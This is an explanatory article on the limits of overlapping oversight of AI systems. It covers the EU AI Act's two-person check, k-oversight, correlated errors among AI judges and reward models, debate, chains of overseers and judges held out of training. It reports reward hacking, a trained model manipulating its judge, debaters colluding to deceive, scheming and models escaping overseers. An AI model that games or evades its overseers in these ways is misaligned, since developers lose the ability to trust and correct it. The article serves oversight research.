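Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires double-checking for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

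The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the main users of the systems it covers, so its practical reach depends heavily on how often lawmakers use this exception.

The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed it to December 2, 2027 for this category of high-risk systems. The amendment did not change the human oversight duties.

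The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article doesn't say that the second person must not see the first one's verdict. Two officers could therefore sign off the same match in turn, much as the nurses did. They would also be comparing the same two images, so a strong resemblance between two different people could mislead them both. An organisation could make the rule more effective by hiding the first verdict, mixing in some known false matches, and having one officer look for other evidence, such as whether the wanted person was in another country that day.

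### How many agents need the power to prevent harm?

Accountability also depends on whether each overseer could have stopped the harm. Under k-oversight, whenever harm occurs, at least k agents must each have had a sure way to prevent it. Mohsen and Naumov proved in August 2026 that k agents are enough to achieve k-oversight wherever it is possible. If harm is possible, fewer can't be enough, so k is the minimum.

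The proof assigns every point in the process a number that measures its distance from harm. Harmful outcomes get 0 and safe outcomes get infinity. No single step may lower the number by more than 1, and every decision must have at least one option that doesn't lower it. If the process starts at k or higher, any route to harm passes through k, k − 1 and so on down to 0. The designer gives agent 1 all the decisions at points numbered 1, agent 2 all those at points numbered 2, and so on up to k. Each agent can then prevent harm by never choosing an option that lowers the number. If harm happens, all k agents must have made a choice that lowered the number. Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient method for finding such a division of decisions or showing that none exists.

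Under this definition, a majority vote can leave no overseer with the power to prevent harm. Suppose three overseers vote in turn on a faulty change to the shop's payment code. If all three must approve it, each can stop it alone, so the process has three-oversight. If only a majority must approve it and the first two do, the change goes out whatever the third does. Neither of the first two had a sure way to stop it, because the other two overseers could have outvoted either one.

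The theorem concerns what agents are able to do, not how hard they try. Three people who can each block a change may all skim it because each expects the others to read it carefully. Giving each of them a veto makes it possible to hold them individually responsible, but they will probably still need individual feedback to keep reading carefully.

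## How does overlap work when overseers' verdicts train the model?

In the examples so far, overseers judged finished work, and their verdicts affected only that work. Developers also use overseers' scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, one or more overseers score them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. If the overseers give high scores to some faulty outputs, training makes those faults more common. This is a form of reward hacking, even if the model does not intend to cheat.

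A panel of judges gives some protection because an output that fools one judge may still get a low score from another. But outputs that fool every judge still score highly, so training pushes the model towards producing them. A shared mistake that affected one output in a hundred before training can affect most outputs afterwards.

### Two judges with a shared blind spot

Selection alone can produce this effect. Suppose an AI agent writes several drafts of a change to the online shop, and the shop keeps the draft with the highest average score from judges A and B. Sound drafts get 8 out of 10 from both. One percent of drafts have a fault that leads A to give them 10 and B to give them 3, and another 1% have a fault that does the reverse. A further 1% have a fault but get 10 from both judges, perhaps because a reassuring comment accompanies it.

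| Number of drafts | Chance that A alone picks a faulty draft | Chance that A and B together pick one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 500 | over 99% | 99% |

With ten drafts, the second judge nearly halves the number of bad choices. With 500, it makes almost no difference, because at least one draft nearly always contains the shared fault. Adding any number of judges with the same blind spot would not change the last column. If a third judge without that blind spot gave a draft with the shared fault a 3, the draft's average would fall to 7.7, just below the 8 of a sound draft.

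### What averaging removes and what it leaves

An early test with real models used reward models, which learn from people's choices between outputs to predict what people will prefer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 of them for each task and model size, starting from five separate runs of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they usually gave their highest scores to different outputs.

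These differences made an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined, more useful than a single model. When five models from different pretraining runs chose the best of many summaries, their choice beat the original system's summary 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for five models from the same pretraining run and 85.3% for one model.

The ensembles still failed where all their members had the same preference. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in a helpful assistant's training data, but about half of its answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

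*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result for an ensemble of n reward models drawn at random from the same source, such as repeated training runs. As n grows, the effect of their independent errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the trained model's performance approaches what it would have been with the source's average reward. If that average is biased, training fits the model to the bias. An error enters the paper's formula as e^(error/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. Halving λ to get more out of training squares this term.

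Afrin and Shihab separate the two kinds of error. Suppose each judge's error on a response is the sum of a part c that all J judges share and an independent part u of the judge's own. Then:

variance of the average error = variance of c + (variance of u)/J

average disagreement = (variance of u) × (J − 1)/J

Averaging judges' scores reduces only the part of the error that is specific to each judge, which is also the only part that disagreement reveals. If each judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the average of five judges has an error variance of 0.52, and adding more judges can never bring it below 0.4. The shared part of the error can't be detected from the scores, because a slightly better response with a slightly smaller shared error would get the same scores. To detect it, an organisation needs an outside signal, such as a fixed program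 that checks the answer.

A single stronger judge is a risky substitute because its own random errors look exactly like an error that all the other judges share, so the panel appears worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside signals solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's.

They also prove a guarantee for limited search. If the judges choose the best of K candidates, their average score overstates the winner's quality by no more than this on average, apart from any constant offset in the scores:

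√(2v × ln K)

Here v caps how widely the average error can spread, and it equals that error's variance if errors are normally distributed. With v = 0.52, the resulting limit on error is 1.9 for 32 candidates and 2.7 for 1,024, so a much larger search does only moderately more damage. Failing to choose the best candidate loses at most twice this limit in quality.

The guarantee assumes that very large errors are rare and stay rare as the search continues. That is plausible when a fixed model writes 32 answers. It is much less plausible in reinforcement learning, where the model learns to produce the kinds of output that the judges get wrong. Afrin and Shihab say their result doesn't cover this case.

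In their main experiment, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and the researchers tried all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges. On the 120 test problems, averaging all five judges' scores picked a correct answer 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer to pick. Five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge on average, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 5.8. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average.

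An earlier test suggests that a panel's scores can improve more than its choices. Using a panel of four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement of the chosen answers' quality by 33% to 46%, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% to 16%. The four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The researchers also tried to calculate a guarantee for the real mathematics problems, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful. A useful guarantee would have required about 100,000 pairs.

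### Debate and critic models

Scalable-oversight methods often give overseers different roles instead of having them all score the same output. In debate, two models argue before a judge. Their work overlaps completely in the sense that both examine the same question, but each gains by exposing the other's mistakes, an incentive that two judges on a panel don't have.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) found some encouraging evidence for this arrangement. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges picked the right side more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other sets gave similar results, and a fourth showed little change in either the judges' accuracy or the debaters' success at misleading them.

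Debate still depends on what the debaters and the judge have in common. If two copies of one model share a false belief, neither will challenge it. If the judge has a bias, training will reward both debaters for appealing to it. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge. Proofs show that honest debaters can win under idealised conditions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites further work on whether such results hold when a debater deliberately makes its argument hard to follow.

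Critic models point out faults in an output to a person, who then judges the output. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists one version, self-critique, among the proposed methods of scalable oversight. How much the critic's and the person's work overlaps depends on what the person reads. Suppose the critic finds 80% of faults and the person would find 50% unaided. If the person only verifies the critic's list, the two catch at most 80%, and the person mainly removes false alarms. If the person also reads the whole output before seeing the list, the two catch 90% when their errors are independent, but only 82% when their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

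When these verdicts train the model, a fault that the critic never mentions and the person never looks for isn't penalized, so training may make it more common. This risk is especially high with self-critique, because a model reviewing its own output probably has the same blind spots it had when writing it.

### Chains of overseers

In nested oversight, people start with a model they trust and use it to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the second model oversees a third, and so on. They hope a long chain of these small steps can extend oversight to models far beyond what people could check directly.

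Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a stronger model, called Houdini, that tries to evade it. They rate both with Elo scores, the system that chess players use, in which a difference in rating predicts the chance of winning:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

A model's rating in the game depends on its general ability, but the same ability can help more in one role than in the other. In code review, for example, overseers may have an advantage because it is hard to hide a working backdoor in a program that must also pass its tests.

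Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more places to fail. Suppose the strongest model is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating as a Guard or a Houdini, and that Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally able Houdinis.

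| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four steps works best here, but it still fails two times in three. Estimated success rates were also poor in the paper's own games. With a 400-point gap in general ability, they were 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, 13.5% for identifying the secret killer in the party game Mafia, and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. The rate for debate was 51.7%, close to the 50% a judge would score by picking sides at random.

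When one flag is enough to stop an item, a panel of overseers fails only if all its members fail, whereas a chain fails if any link does. If each overseer succeeds 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a panel of three fails in 0.1% of cases and a chain of three fails in about 27%.

Correlation between failures also has a different effect in a chain, where it raises the chance that every link succeeds. If two links each succeed 80% of the time, the chain succeeds 64% of the time when their failures are independent and 70.4% when they have a correlation of 0.4, because more of the failures occur in the same chains. This offers little reassurance to a developer who runs only one chain. Engels and colleagues assume that the steps are independent and note that, in practice, errors might build up or partly cancel out.

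Each model in a simple chain has only one overseer, so overlap requires adding a second Guard at each step. In the four-step example, two Guards per step would raise the chain's chance of success from 33% to 79% if their errors were independent, and to 57% if their errors had a correlation of 0.4. The gain is much larger than a second check usually brings because it applies at every link. The Guards should be as different as possible. Using different models may also help if the weaker model's labels train the stronger one, since Goel and colleagues found that such training worked best between dissimilar models.

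### Correlated evidence in safety assessments

Before releasing a new model or letting it train the next one, a company has to judge whether the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could do much of the research for this judgement and still produce a badly overconfident answer, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Each study might be sound by itself, and the mistake would come from combining the studies as if they were independent.

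Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. Ten studies test the model. Each would always clear a safe model, but would also clear a scheming model half the time. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the model, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, every study will clear a scheming model. If all ten clear the model, the chance that it is scheming is then about 1.1%, a hundred times higher. Adding more studies with the same assumption, however many, would barely lower it.

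Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation: AI agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal signals. Others are harder to see because groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, as in Chen's example with three overseers. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study based on the assumption that it couldn't would fail at once.

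Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers share errors too, but argue that science has advanced anyway because it corrects itself mainly by testing ideas and discarding those that fail. But nobody can safely release a powerful model to test whether it will cause a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the errors in AI research to be harder to spot, because developers train agents for human approval and because there will be far more papers to review.

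Scalable oversight doesn't yet solve this. Debate can break a claim into logical steps, so refuting one step refutes the argument. But a safety assessment has to combine many probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say no existing method, including debate, does this well.

They suggest several remedies:

- AI agents could condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. A separate agent would test the summary by trying to predict the original conclusions from it.
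- Researchers could test whether AI agents can forecast sets of related events, which requires the same skill as combining related evidence.
- One team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.
- Safety engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and AI researchers could do the same.

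Asking an agent to choose the most important papers would reduce the number of links to consider, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement. Most of these remedies are still proposals, and the paper doesn't measure how correlated AI safety research is.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Many AI companies plan to use several safety techniques at once, so that one may work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this strategy depends heavily on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

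Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions might cause each of seven techniques to fail. The table shows their answers for five of the techniques. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback or weak-to-strong training | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept high costs | works | works | unclear | works |
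| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | may fail | may fail | may fail | works |
| Models learn to fake good behaviour early in training | may fail | may fail | works | may fail |
| AI systems collude | works | may fail | may fail | works |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | may fail | may fail | may fail | works |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | may fail | may fail | may fail | works |
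| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |

The techniques in the first two columns are the cheapest to use, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so combining them adds little protection. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers the other's weaknesses except in the last row, where both may fail. The two techniques missing from the table, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, have fewer weaknesses but would be expensive. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results.

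These entries are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. It is inconsistent in places. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both. The table also gives all seven conditions equal weight, although pairing two techniques that share one very likely weakness could be worse than pairing two that share several unlikely ones.

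### Keeping some overseers out of training

A developer can keep some overseers out of training and use them only to test the trained model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using models that answered medical and scientific questions. One AI judge scored each answer against a list of requirements, and those scores trained the model. A panel of three stronger judges from different developers also assessed the answers but had no influence on training.

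Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the requirements that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel judges rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training scores kept rising throughout, so a developer looking only at them would have seen steady progress. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

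The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. For instance, both accepted answers that met only part of a requirement. The panel's judges may have made some of the same mistakes. The researchers counted a mistake only when every panel judge rejected the answer, so their figures would leave out any mistake that even one panel judge also made.

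Separate judges can also share a flawed list of requirements. Even after training with the stronger judge, judges that used the list preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. To catch this, some of the overseers whose verdicts don't train the model should work without the list.

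Using an overseer from another developer is not enough either, because a trick learned against one overseer can work on another. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with scores from a Qwen judge, which had learned from one of OpenAI's open models. The Llama model learned to write text that manipulated the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and preferred the Llama model's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

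Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem with evaluators trained on the same data as the reward models. An evaluator that had not seen that data revealed more reward hacking. A test that runs the program or checks an answer against a separate record should be even safer, since persuasive text can't affect it.

Keeping an overseer out of training removes its contribution to the training score. How much this worsens the score depends on which overseer is left out. Suppose there are five judges whose errors each have a variance of 1. The errors of any two of the first four have a correlation of 0.6, while the fifth judge's errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with those of each other judge.

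| Judge kept out of training | Variance of the average error in training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| One of the four similar judges | 0.51 |
| The different judge | 0.70 |

Leaving one of the similar judges out of training doesn't raise the error variance, but that judge would make a poor test because it shares so many errors with the judges that remain. The different judge would make a much better test, but leaving it out raises the error variance by about a third. If a mistaken release would be very harmful, leaving out the different judge is probably still the better choice, because a slightly worse training score is less dangerous than a shared error that nobody notices. A developer could also look for a second judge unlike the rest, and use one for training and the other for testing.

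Testing adds expense. Mahmoud and colleagues needed three calls to leading models for every requirement of every answer they tested. As a cheaper alternative, they measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when it could see the requirements. In all four of their main training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training. Developers can also look for weaknesses before training starts, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which known flaws in a judge a model will learn to exploit.

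An overseer kept out of training loses its independence if developers consult it too often. If they save 20 versions of a model and release the one it scores highest, some of that score will come from the overseer's mistakes. The same happens if they change the training after every bad result until the overseer approves. A developer could therefore use one such overseer to compare versions and keep another, that relies on different evidence, for a single test of the final model.
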